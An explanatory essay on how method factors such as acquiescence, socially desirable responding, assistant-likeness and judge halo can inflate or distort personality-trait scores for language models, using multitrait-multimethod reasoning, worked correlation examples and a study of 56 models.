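# Method factors in language model trait data: social desirability, acquiescence and assistant-likeness

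## What a method factor is and how language models are scored on traits

Researchers score language models on personality traits much as they score people. They give the models questionnaires, have other models grade their replies, observe their behavior in games and tests, or take measurements from their internal states. The resulting trait score represents how much of a disposition, such as agreeableness, caution or honesty, a model has. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats these dispositions as systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about feelings behind them.

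A language model can score high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and honesty without having three separate good traits, even when two sources give the same result. For example, a model might agree with most of the statements on all three scales of a questionnaire, and a second model that grades its replies to users might also rate it highly on all three. A model that agrees with almost any statement would get the same questionnaire scores, provided that agreement mostly counts towards the trait. So would a model that picks whichever answer looks good. The grader may have given high marks on all three traits because the replies were polite and tidy. The high scores may also come from post-training, the training after next-word prediction that turns a model into an assistant. If post-training teaches a single role, the helpful assistant, then agreeable, conscientious and honest answers may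 all be part of that role.

In psychology, a method factor is shared variation in scores that comes from how traits are measured rather than from the traits themselves. A general factor is one dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among many trait scores, whatever its cause. It may therefore be a method factor, a real and broad disposition, or some of each. The assistant role is hard to classify because a role that a model keeps up everywhere could arguably count as a disposition.

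### Where the numbers come from

A measurement channel is a way of obtaining trait scores. The easiest to run is self-report, in which the model receives a statement (an item) with a response scale, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and returns a number. Agreeing indicates more of the trait on a forward-keyed item and less on a reverse-keyed one, so the researcher flips reverse-keyed answers before averaging. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give two examples from a neuroticism scale, the forward-keyed "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Because models answer with some randomness, careful researchers repeat the questions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave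 each model each of 300 items 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and averaged the answers.

For judge ratings, a language model (the judge) rates another model's replies to prompts that don't ask about its character, using stated criteria. Contreras wrote 20 everyday user requests, collected five replies to each from every model, and had three judges rate each reply on five statements, one per trait. For the human ratings, 151 people rated a sample of the same replies. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) have a judge first check whether a reply contains any evidence about the trait, and only then score the reply from 0 to 100.

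Behavioural measures score what a model does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures risk-taking with a card game, sycophancy with a conformity test, and honesty with a task on how well the model's confidence matches its answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also compares questionnaire scores with behaviour in tasks. Simple counts from the text, such as words per reply or the number of disclaimers, are behavioural measures too. *Open Character Training* (2025) uses a less common method, ranking traits by Elo rating, which is calculated from the results of pairwise contests, as in chess.

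The last channel uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, rather than the meaning of its output. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) average the activations at a middle layer of the network over all the words of a reply, which gives one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then subtract the average point for replies in which the model plays other characters from the average point for its ordinary assistant replies. The result is a direction, and the trait score is a new reply's position along it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven such directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, during a model's further training.

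### Correlation, factors and reliability

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together over the same cases, which can be people, models, or versions of one model. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation.

Ten traits give 45 correlations, which factor analysis can summarise. It assumes that two scores correlate because they depend on the same factor, one of a few unobserved variables. A score's loading on a factor is the strength of that dependence. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from case to case, without assuming any unobserved variables. It then finds the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component "explains 40% of the variance", that sum captures 40% of the total spread in the scores.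 Researchers name the factors or components by looking at which scores load most heavily on them.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same answer. The usual estimate for a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting. In its standardised form, for k items whose answers correlate at r̄ on average,

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

Twenty items with an average correlation of only .30 reach an alpha of .90. Alpha does not depend on why the items correlate, and Meyer and colleagues stress that a response habit can make items correlate just as a trait can. High alpha is therefore poor evidence for a trait. Low reliability is still a problem, because random error weakens every correlation between the score and other measures. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a score with reliability .40 cannot be expected to correlate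 above about .63 (the square root of .40) with anything, even a perfectly measured criterion.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The standard tool for separating trait from method comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every test score mixes a trait with a method, and that separating the two requires at least two traits and at least two methods. To build the matrix, a researcher measures each trait by each method and puts all the correlations in one table. Convergent validity is the degree to which scores for the same trait agree across methods, and discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different traits can be told apart.

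One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren who were rated by their classmates and took a word-association test. Three of the traits are enough to show the layout. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Rated courtesy | Rated honesty | Rated poise | Tested courtesy | Tested honesty | Tested poise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
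| Rated courtesy | (.82) | | | | | |
| Rated honesty | .74 | (.80) | | | | |
| Rated poise | .63 | .65 | (.74) | | | |
| Tested courtesy | **.13** | .14 | .10 | (.28) | | |
| Tested honesty | .06 | **.12** | .16 | .27 | (.38) | |
| Tested poise | .01 | .08 | **.10** | .19 | .37 | (.42) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria, of which the first concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity:

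1. The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to matter. Here they are .13, .12 and .10.
2. Each bold value should exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method with it, meaning its neighbours in the lower left block. Tested honesty correlates at .12 with rated honesty but at .16 with rated poise.
3. Each bold value should exceed the correlations between different traits measured the same way. For courtesy that means .13 against .74 and .63 in the ratings.
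4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. In the ratings the closest pair is courtesy and honesty; in the test it is honesty and poise.

The data fail every criterion. Rated courtesy correlates with rated honesty almost as highly as the reliabilities of the two ratings allow, so the classmates were probably reporting something close to one overall opinion. The test scores reflected almost none of that opinion. Anyone who had seen only the ratings would have had three reliable scores and no sign of the problem.

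Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the criteria rely on raw correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error, and have no significance tests. The criteria also don't clearly separate traits from methods. Campbell and Fiske acknowledged this, noting that one tester may treat a habit of agreeing as a nuisance while another studies it as a trait.

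It can be hard to tell whether a general factor reflects traits or method. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial items. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the verbal or pictorial form for about 21%, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for about 11%. The general factor might reflect know-how that both subjects draw on, but it might equally reflect the multiple-choice format or how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske called such a factor uninterpretable until researchers add methods that differ more and traits that overlap less.

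### Shared sources, and when they create a factor

The method factors suspected in work on language models are mostly directional response bias, socially desirable responding, assistant-likeness and halo. Directional response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to choose one labelled option, whatever the item says. Acquiescence is the form that leans towards agreeing. It differs from sycophancy, which Lin defines as fitting answers to a user's stated views. An acquiescent model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert, even when no user has stated a view. Socially desirable responding means answering in a way that makes the respondent look good. It depends on what the item says, so reverse-keyed items do not cancel it, though they can cancel acquiescence. Assistant-likeness is how close a model's answers, output or activations are to the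 helpful assistant role. Halo is correlation among a rater's scores on separate criteria that comes from one overall impression. Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who in 1920 thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices should correlate at .63.

Even a strong tendency of this kind produces no factor if it affects every model equally. For example, suppose agreeableness and honesty are unrelated across fifty models, and every model then adds half a point to every answer. Both averages rise by half a point, so each model stays as far from the average as before. A correlation depends only on those distances, so it stays at zero. If instead some models add nothing, some half a point and some a whole point, the models that add the most tend to score higher on both scales, and the two traits become correlated. The same is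 true in the response model of Meyer and colleagues, where each language model has its own bias term and only the variance of that term across models enters the correlations.

Evidence that models as a group rate themselves more favourably than people do shows a shared shift in scores. Explaining a shared factor also requires evidence that some models do this more than others. Lin describes a "factorial collapse" in which nearly every desirable item gets close to full marks and a single general factor results. This can happen only if some models score nearer the ceiling than others, because if they all score at the ceiling there is no variation to correlate. Similarly, a judge that is generous to every model raises the averages, but it creates a factor when it is more generous to the models whose style it favours.

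### Three kinds of data

Whether a tendency varies depends on what the cases are, and studies of language models use three quite different sorts.

In default-state data, each case is a different model answering as it normally does, so a factor describes how models differ from one another. For example, in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, without telling them who to answer as.

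In persona data, each case is a character played by the same model. Lu and colleagues prompted each of their models to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies per role. Any habit that the model keeps in every role is constant across cases, so it cannot produce a factor. But the roles vary widely in how close they are to the assistant, partly because the researchers chose a list that runs from consultant to ghost.

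The third sort also starts with one model, but each case is a version that researchers have pushed towards a particular trait. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits, by further training and also by prompts and examples, and scored every version on every trait. A factor in these data describes which traits change together when a model is pushed this way, including any side effects of training itself.

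A factor found in one sort of data need not exist in the others. Psychologists face a similar problem, because the relation between two variables across people can differ from the relation within one person. For height and weight the two relations are similar, since taller people are heavier and a growing child also gains weight. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses this example to introduce ergodicity, the case where the two relations are identical. Often they differ, as in a study recounted in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, where fear and avoidance correlated positively across people but were unrelated within some individuals and negatively related within a few. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* extends the point to factor analysis, where a structure found between people may not describe any one of them.

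Kocielnik and colleagues compute correlations between channels within one model at a time, across about 54 combinations of sampling settings and system prompts. A positive correlation means that a model tends to act on an intention more under the settings where it reports more of it. It doesn't show whether models that report more of an intention than other models also act on it more. Testing that requires data from models in their default state.

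## How a shared factor inflates agreement and hides poor separation of traits

Agreement between two channels is good evidence for a trait only if the channels would err in different ways. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives this as the reason for using several methods, each of which may have flaws, but ideally not the same ones. A simple model shows how much a shared flaw can raise agreement and why the multitrait-multimethod matrix may not reveal it.

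### A model with two channels

Take two traits, honesty and caution, and measure both by self-report and by judge ratings across a set of language models. Standardise every score to mean 0 and variance 1, and write it as

score = a × trait + g × method factor + error.

The trait and the method factor also have variance 1, so the loadings a and g show how strongly the score depends on each. Each channel has one method factor, which affects its honesty and caution scores equally. In self-report it might be a readiness to pick the flattering answer, and in judge ratings it might be the overall impression that a model's replies make. The two method factors correlate at c, which is high if the models that flatter themselves also tend to impress the judge, and 0 if there is no connection.

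Assume for now that honesty and caution are unrelated, that neither has anything to do with the method factors, and that the errors are unrelated to everything. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. Multiplying out two scores of this form gives nine terms, and every term that pairs unrelated quantities averages to zero. What remains depends on which scores we compare:

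- Honesty by self-report and honesty by judge share the trait, which contributes a², and have related method factors, which contribute g²c. So r_same = a² + g²c.
- Honesty by self-report and caution by judge have only the related method factors in common. So r_cross = g²c.
- Honesty and caution, both by self-report, contain the very same method factor. So r_within = g².

Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004) give the general equations in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, where loadings differ from score to score and traits may correlate. They stress that the inflation depends on the product of the method correlation and the two method loadings, so two highly correlated methods cause little inflation if the scores barely depend on either.

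If a = .4 and g = .7, the trait accounts for 16% of the variance in each score, the method factor for 49% and error for the other 35%.

| Correlation between method factors (c) | Same trait, different channels (r_same) | Different traits, different channels (r_cross) | Different traits, same channel (r_within) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .16 | 0 | .49 |
| .5 | .405 | .245 | .49 |
| .8 | .552 | .392 | .49 |

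When c is 0, the problem is easy to see in the matrix because the two honesty scores barely agree, and self-reported honesty correlates three times as strongly with self-reported caution as with judged honesty. When c is .5, agreement looks acceptable but is still below .49.

At c = .8 the matrix passes every Campbell-Fiske comparison. Agreement is .552, which is well above zero, above the .392 for different traits in different channels, and above the .49 for different traits in the same channel. Because the loadings are equal, the traits also correlate in the same pattern within and between channels. But the traits still contribute only .16 of the agreement, and the shared bias contributes the other .392, or 71%.

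So the more the channels share a bias, the better the matrix looks. Increasing c raises r_same and leaves r_within unchanged, and the matrix starts to pass once a² exceeds g²(1 − c), which in this example happens when c is about .67.

These values assume stronger method effects than research on people usually finds. Conway and colleagues used five reviews covering 147 matrices, in which trait loadings averaged .55, method loadings .50 and method correlations .28. At those averages, method effects account for only .07 of a same-trait correlation of .37. Three quarters of the matrices had an average method loading below .65 and an average method correlation below .49. A judge and the model it rates could plausibly have more in common than two human sources, since both are language models and have often had similar post-training, but that needs evidence.

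Some psychologists doubt that the problem is general, even in people. Spector argues in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* that it is an oversimplification to assume a shared method automatically inflates correlations, and he wants researchers to study how a particular method biases a particular measure. The model is compatible with this view, since g can be close to zero, and it shows what happens when g and c are both large.

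### Recovering the trait part

Subtracting r_cross from r_same leaves a², which is .16 in every row of the table. The different-trait correlation is the baseline agreement between channels when they have no trait in common. Campbell and Fiske saw that overlapping methods raise all the correlations between two channels. They thought that in practice researchers could hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the shared method produces.

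One of their examples, data on people that Carroll published in 1952, shows why the baseline matters. Five personality traits were measured by a questionnaire, by direct self-ratings and by peer ratings. For the same trait, the questionnaire correlated on average .52 with the self-ratings but only .33 with the peer ratings. Correlations between different traits were also higher between the questionnaire and the self-ratings (.27) than between the questionnaire and the peer ratings (.14), as one would expect if people describe themselves with the same slant both times. Subtracting these from the same-trait correlations leaves .25 and .19, which removes about two thirds of the questionnaire's extra agreement with the self-ratings.

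*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. They had models play personas and scored six traits through a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and free answers that a judge graded. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same trait agreed across channels more than scores for different traits did. They argue that a response style moving all six traits together could not produce this result. That is right if the style acts alone, since r_same and r_cross are equal when a is 0. But a trait component of any size, however small, can produce the result, and they accept that a bias common to the three channels may still inflate the agreement.

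### When the subtraction fails

The gap equals a² only under the assumptions above, and each can fail. The most serious problem is that the traits may truly correlate. If honesty and caution correlate at t, then r_cross becomes a²t + g²c, r_within becomes a²t + g², and the gap shrinks to a²(1 − t). With t = .5, half of a² is counted in the baseline instead of the gap.

Correlated traits can produce the same matrix as correlated methods. The figures .552, .392 and .49 came from weak, unrelated traits and a strong shared bias, but they also result if a is .74, the traits correlate at .71, g is .31 and the channels share no bias. In the second case, most of the systematic variance in each score reflects its trait. The three correlations alone cannot show which account is true, and a statistical model that assumes c = 0 will produce the second, more favorable one by default. Conway and colleagues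 simulated 3,600 matrices and found that a popular model of this kind substantially overestimated both trait loadings and trait correlations when method loadings and method correlations were high.

Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a 1937 study that measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in rats with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Different drives correlated at .31 to .43 across the two devices, which could mean either that the drives were related or that the devices were. They thought the devices were about as independent as one could hope for, which favours related drives, but they based that judgement on knowledge of the apparatus, not on the correlations. A zero correlation between traits across methods can also mislead. With a = .4, g = .7 and c = .2, two traits that truly correlate at −.61 will show no correlation across methods, because the negative relation between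 the traits cancels the positive one between the methods.

Campbell and Fiske's advice to add less closely related traits helps only if the suspected bias also affects those traits. Suppose claiming to be honest is flattering, while claiming to like long sentences is neither flattering nor embarrassing. A bias towards flattering answers will barely change the score for liking long sentences, so we can learn little from the low correlation between the two scores about how much the bias has raised the honesty scores.

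The same difficulty arises whenever a bias affects traits unequally. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which it did. If a = .4 and c = .8 as before, but g is .8 for honesty and .4 for talkativeness, honesty agrees across channels at .672 and correlates with talkativeness at .256. The gap of .416 is more than twice the true trait part. For talkativeness, the gap is only .032.

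A single method factor per channel may also be too simple. *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion?* compares teachers' ratings of three traits with the students' own reports. Teachers who overrated a student on one trait tended to overrate that student on the others, but these tendencies correlated at only .47 to .70, and a single method factor fitted the data significantly worse. If the corresponding correlation were .6 in the c = .8 example, r_cross would fall from .392 to .235. The gap would then be .317, about half of it from bias specific to one trait but common to both channels.

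A bias may also raise honesty scores while lowering power-seeking scores. With loadings of .7 and −.7 and c = .8, the two traits correlate at −.392 across channels, which looks like excellent separation of good from bad. Reversing the power-seeking score, so that high means little power-seeking, returns the correlation to +.392, which is a sign that the traits may be poorly separated.

Finally, the trait may be related to the method factor. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* notes that researchers usually rule this out for statistical convenience. But an honest model, for example, might admit more faults, and so give less flattering answers and make a poorer impression on the judge. If honesty alone correlated at −.3 with both method factors, its gap would fall from .16 to .076, and the subtraction would undervalue a real trait.

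### Patterns that tell the sources apart

Researchers can use the model to work out how much distortion a method factor can cause, but to identify the factor they have to look at which scores load on it and in which direction. The table gives the rule for each suspected source, followed by its prediction for three invented questionnaire items. A plus means that a language model with more of the tendency agrees more with the item, and a minus means that it agrees less. The signs refer to raw answers, before reverse-scoring.

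| Source | What a score's loading follows | "I keep my promises" | "I lose my temper easily" | "I have happy memories of childhood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | The direction of the response: every "agree" counts alike | + | + | + |
| Socially desirable responding | How good the answer makes the respondent look | + | − | + |
| Assistant-likeness | Fit with the assistant role, including denial of human experience | + | − | − |
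| Halo | Which judge gave the score, and in which rating call | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

All three response tendencies predict agreement with "I keep my promises", so a questionnaire full of such items would produce a strong general factor without showing which tendency caused it. Undesirable statements that count towards a trait, such as "I lose my temper easily" on a neuroticism scale, separate acquiescence from the other two, because only acquiescence predicts agreement with them. Comparing forward- and reverse-keyed answers works in a similar way.

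Reverse-keyed items do not cancel desirability, however, so desirability counts as trait variance in the analysis by Meyer and colleagues. Items that vary in how attractively they express the same trait would help to separate desirability from the trait. "I tell people the truth" and "I tell people truths that hurt them" both concern honesty, but agreeing with the second does much less to make a respondent look good.

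Desirability and assistant-likeness are the hardest pair to separate, because the assistant role consists largely of things people admire. The useful items are those where the desirable answer differs from the assistant-like one. For example, a happy childhood is a good thing for a person to report, but a model playing the assistant has reason to deny having had one. Character traits can serve the same purpose. In the activations that Lu and colleagues studied, "enigmatic", "dramatic" and "subversive" all lay far from the assistant. Only "subversive" is an obvious fault, so the other two make better test cases.

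Plisiecki and colleagues tested this distinction by having people rate questionnaire items for social desirability and inner-life content, meaning how much agreeing with an item implies that the respondent has feelings or lived experience. Each rating predicted an item's association with the main component in their data, with the other held constant. They also asked the models to answer as a typical human. That instruction removes the reason to deny human experience, so differences caused by such denial should shrink. Differences in desirability need not shrink, although a model may also have its own idea of how flattering a typical human's answers are.

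Changing the rating procedure can reveal halo. If honesty and caution ratings correlate less when a separate call handles each criterion, or when different judges rate the two, halo contributed to the original correlation. A 1954 study of people, reprinted by Campbell and Fiske, suggests how large such effects can be. When observers rated popularity and expansiveness as part of the same task, the two traits correlated at .84 in one situation and .73 in another. When group members reported on each other through a separate task for each trait, the correlation was .47.

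The same observers rated both situations, so the example also shows a bias shared across channels. Ratings of popularity in the two situations correlated at .66 and ratings of expansiveness at .76, but different traits correlated at .58 and .66. The average same-trait correlation of .71 was therefore only .09 higher than the average correlation between different traits.

Changing the judge will not remove a preference that all judges share. If every judge gives higher marks to replies in a typical assistant style, the ratings will correlate across judges just as they would if the rated models had a real general disposition. A pair of replies with the same content in different styles can then serve as the equivalent of a separating item, because a judge that scores only the honesty of the content should give both the same mark.

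### Why reliability does not help

Researchers often respond to a doubtful score by making it more reliable, which reduces random error but not the variance from a shared factor. If a = .4 and g = .7 for a single item, averaging ten such items with independent errors leaves the trait and method variance unchanged and cuts the error variance to a tenth. Reliability rises from .65 to .95. With c = .8, agreement between the channels rises from .55 to .81, and the correlation between different traits across channels rises from .39 to .57. However many items the researcher adds, the trait never accounts for more than .16 out of .65, or about 25%, of the variance in the average.

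Meyer and colleagues found alphas of .85 to .96 on scales whose items nearly all ran in one direction, and alphas around zero or below on balanced scales. The useful change was balancing the direction of the items rather than changing how many there were.

Correcting for unreliability has the same limitation. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the correlation between error-free scores. With both reliabilities at .65, it raises .552 to .85 and .392 to .60, the same values that infinitely many similar items would give. Marsh and colleagues apply the Campbell-Fiske criteria to latent correlations, which also allow for random error. This makes comparisons fairer when some scores are noisier than others, but it doesn't remove a bias common to the channels.

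The correction can also be too small. With c = 0, two scores for the same trait correlate at .16, and correction raises this only to .25, although the trait behind both scores is identical. This happens because the reliability of .65 includes variance from the method factor as well as the trait, a problem Podsakoff and colleagues warn about. They report that in people, averaged over seven syntheses of earlier studies, traits accounted for 41% of the variance in scores, methods for 24% and random error for 33%. A reliability of .65 would then be .41 trait and .24 method.

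In uncorrected data, random error and method variance partly cancel. Lance and colleagues (2010) concluded from studies in organisational research that random error lowers correlations by almost as much as common methods raise them. In the averages from Conway and colleagues, the traits correlated at .41, and two traits measured by the same method would show an observed correlation of .37, which is close to that value. Correcting for unreliability removes the random error but leaves the method variance, so the corrected correlation is .68.

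Averaging over more judges also shrinks the errors peculiar to each one, which makes the ratings more reliable. But Contreras notes that neither using several judges nor checking their agreement deals with a bias they all share. If three judges all mistake a confident tone for honesty, their average rating will measure confident tone more precisely than any one judge's rating does.

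## Acquiescence and other directional response bias

On reverse-keyed items, a tendency to agree and a high level of the trait push the answer in opposite directions, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Meyer and colleagues built a formal response model on this idea and tested it on 56 language models. They found that the language models differed mainly in which end of the scale they leaned towards, and much less in the traits.

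### Separating the trait from the bias

In the response model, one respondent's answer to one item is

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones. The bias shifts both kinds of answer by the same amount, upwards in a respondent who tends to agree and downwards in one who tends to disagree.

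Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean raw answer is then F = trait + bias on the forward-keyed items and R = 2m − trait + bias on the reverse-keyed items. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Take a model with a trait level of 3 on a 1–5 scale and a bias of +1. Its mean answer is 3 + 1 = 4 on the forward-keyed items and 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 on the reverse-keyed ones. To score the reverse-keyed answers, a researcher subtracts them from 6, which gives 2. The same model therefore scores 4 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, 2 on one with only reverse-keyed items, and 3, the correct value, on one with equal numbers of each. In general, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed,

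score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias.

The same two means show what makes a group of respondents differ from one another. Write T for the variance of the trait across respondents and B for the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are unrelated. F and R then each have variance B + T, and their covariance is B − T, because the bias moves them together and the trait moves them apart. Their correlation is r = (B − T)/(B + T), so the share of the variance that comes from bias is

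B/(B + T) = (1 + r)/2.

A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally to the differences, and +1 means respondents differ only in bias. The share of the differences due to bias does not measure how large the bias is. If fifty models all had nearly the same level of agreeableness, even a small bias could account for most of the differences among them.

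### What 56 models showed

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models. They treated each model as one respondent and presented each item in a fresh conversation. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait or facet. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured risk preference through questionnaires and choices between gambles. For comparison, they used existing data from 20,993 people on the personality questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk instruments.

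The five personality scales are nearly balanced, with 40% to 60% of their items reverse-keyed. The table gives the correlation between the means of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on each scale.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| Without 5 models that gave one answer throughout | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
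| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

People who agreed more with "I worry about things" agreed less with "I keep my cool", whereas models that agreed more with one also agreed more with the other. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Excluding the five models that returned the same number for all 300 items lowers the range for models only slightly, to about 78% to 87%.

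Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between bias and log parameter count was between −.14 and −.25 on the five scales, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism.

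Even so, the forward-reverse correlations were positive among the proprietary models, though weaker than among the open-weight ones. Part of the reason must be that the proprietary models differ little from one another in the trait, since their bias on two of the scales was no larger than a typical person's. If developers train their models towards similar characters, the bias share can therefore stay high even as the bias itself shrinks.

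On 14 instruments with enough items of both kinds, Meyer and colleagues also compared each model's profile on forward-keyed items with its profile on reverse-keyed items. Their mismatch index averaged .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open-weight ones, against .09 for the average human profile. This comparison favours humans because their responses were averaged first, so some people's tendency to agree offset others' tendency to disagree, whereas each model was scored individually.

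### Why the most reliable scales were the least balanced

The models' answers looked less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, that share correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with a much weaker −.41 in people. When all or almost all of an instrument's items were keyed in one direction, the items correlated at .61 on average, which produced the alphas of .85 and higher mentioned earlier. On balanced instruments the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one behavioural task.

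The response model explains the pattern. After reverse-scoring, two items keyed the same way share both trait and bias, so their covariance is T + B. Two items keyed in opposite ways share the trait, but the bias now enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is T − B. For a long scale the average over all pairs is close to

T + (1 − 2p)² × B.

Reverse-keying half the items removes the bias's contribution to the consistency of the answers and leaves the trait's contribution unchanged. A balanced instrument therefore shows how consistent the answers are without the bias. People's answers are still consistent on such instruments, but the models' answers hardly are.

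In a test of simulated survey respondents, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated item about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But it contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing personality items, such as by endorsing both a characteristic and its opposite, while people did so on about 8%. Repeating a question would not have exposed these contradictions.

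By the same arithmetic, directional bias creates a general factor. Suppose two traits are unrelated across models, each scale has many items, each model has the same bias on both scales, and both scales have the same share p of reverse-keyed items. The covariance between the two scores is then (1 − 2p)² × B. With a bias share of 85%, in the middle of the range Meyer and colleagues found, the two scores correlate as follows.

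| Reverse-keyed items on each scale | Bias left in the score | Correlation between two unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | .85 |
| 10% | 80% | .78 |
| 25% | 50% | .59 |
| 40% | 20% | .18 |
| 45% | 10% | .05 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

A few reverse-keyed items do little to reduce the bias. When one in ten items is reverse-keyed, scales for two unrelated traits still correlate at .78. If one scale is mostly forward-keyed and the other mostly reverse-keyed, the bias makes the correlation negative, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the traits are opposites.

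Behavioural tasks have the same weakness. In a choice between a safe and a risky gamble, a model that always picks option B will look risk-seeking if the risky gamble is always B, and cautious if it is always A. Meyer and colleagues treat the position of the risky option as the equivalent of keying, and found that the link between balance and consistency held for tasks as well as questionnaires. But the tasks are weaker evidence. In one, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles were about gains or losses, so a change in the model's choices could come from either. In another, the options were in random order for people but in a fixed order for models.

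If the same directional bias affected questionnaires and tasks, it could make the two channels seem to confirm each other. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size within a questionnaire but less so between self-reports and tasks. In the two-channel model above, directional bias therefore has a large loading g in each channel but probably only a modest correlation c between them. It explains why traits correlate within one questionnaire better than it explains why a questionnaire agrees with a different kind of measure.

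### How far the result reaches

The gradient held when the procedure changed. The researchers varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its internal probabilities for each option, and whether the response scale was in the usual order or reversed. The correlation between balance and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions and was nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

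The panel is a larger limitation. Ten proprietary models are too few to support separate conclusions about them, and half of all the models had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models most people use. The figure of 81% to 90% describes this mixture and may not hold for a group of leading models. All the models had gone through post-training, so the study cannot show whether the bias existed before post-training.

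Meyer and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that is 55% likely to choose "agree" over "disagree" will then agree every time, which could exaggerate a slight preference. The researchers think random sampling would change little, given the size of the effects, but they did not test this.

A deeper problem is that many items presuppose a human life. A language model has no experience of parties to draw on, so a lean towards one end of the scale may determine its answer to "I like to go to parties". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with factual questions. Models tended to answer "no" when they lacked the relevant knowledge, and did so less when the researchers supplied context or allowed "I don't know". If the same thing happens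 with personality items, the bias should be smaller on items about what a model does, such as correcting a user's mistake. The data from Meyer and colleagues can't settle this, nor can they show whether the models lack stable dispositions or the instruments fail to measure them.

Other evidence does show stable differences between models once directional bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how moral, exciting or concrete each word is. They split every rating into what all the models agreed on, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular reaction to that word, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's particular reactions on one quality were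 also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other thirteen than from other models' reactions. Rating words is very different from having a trait, but the result shows that models differ in more than how they use a scale.

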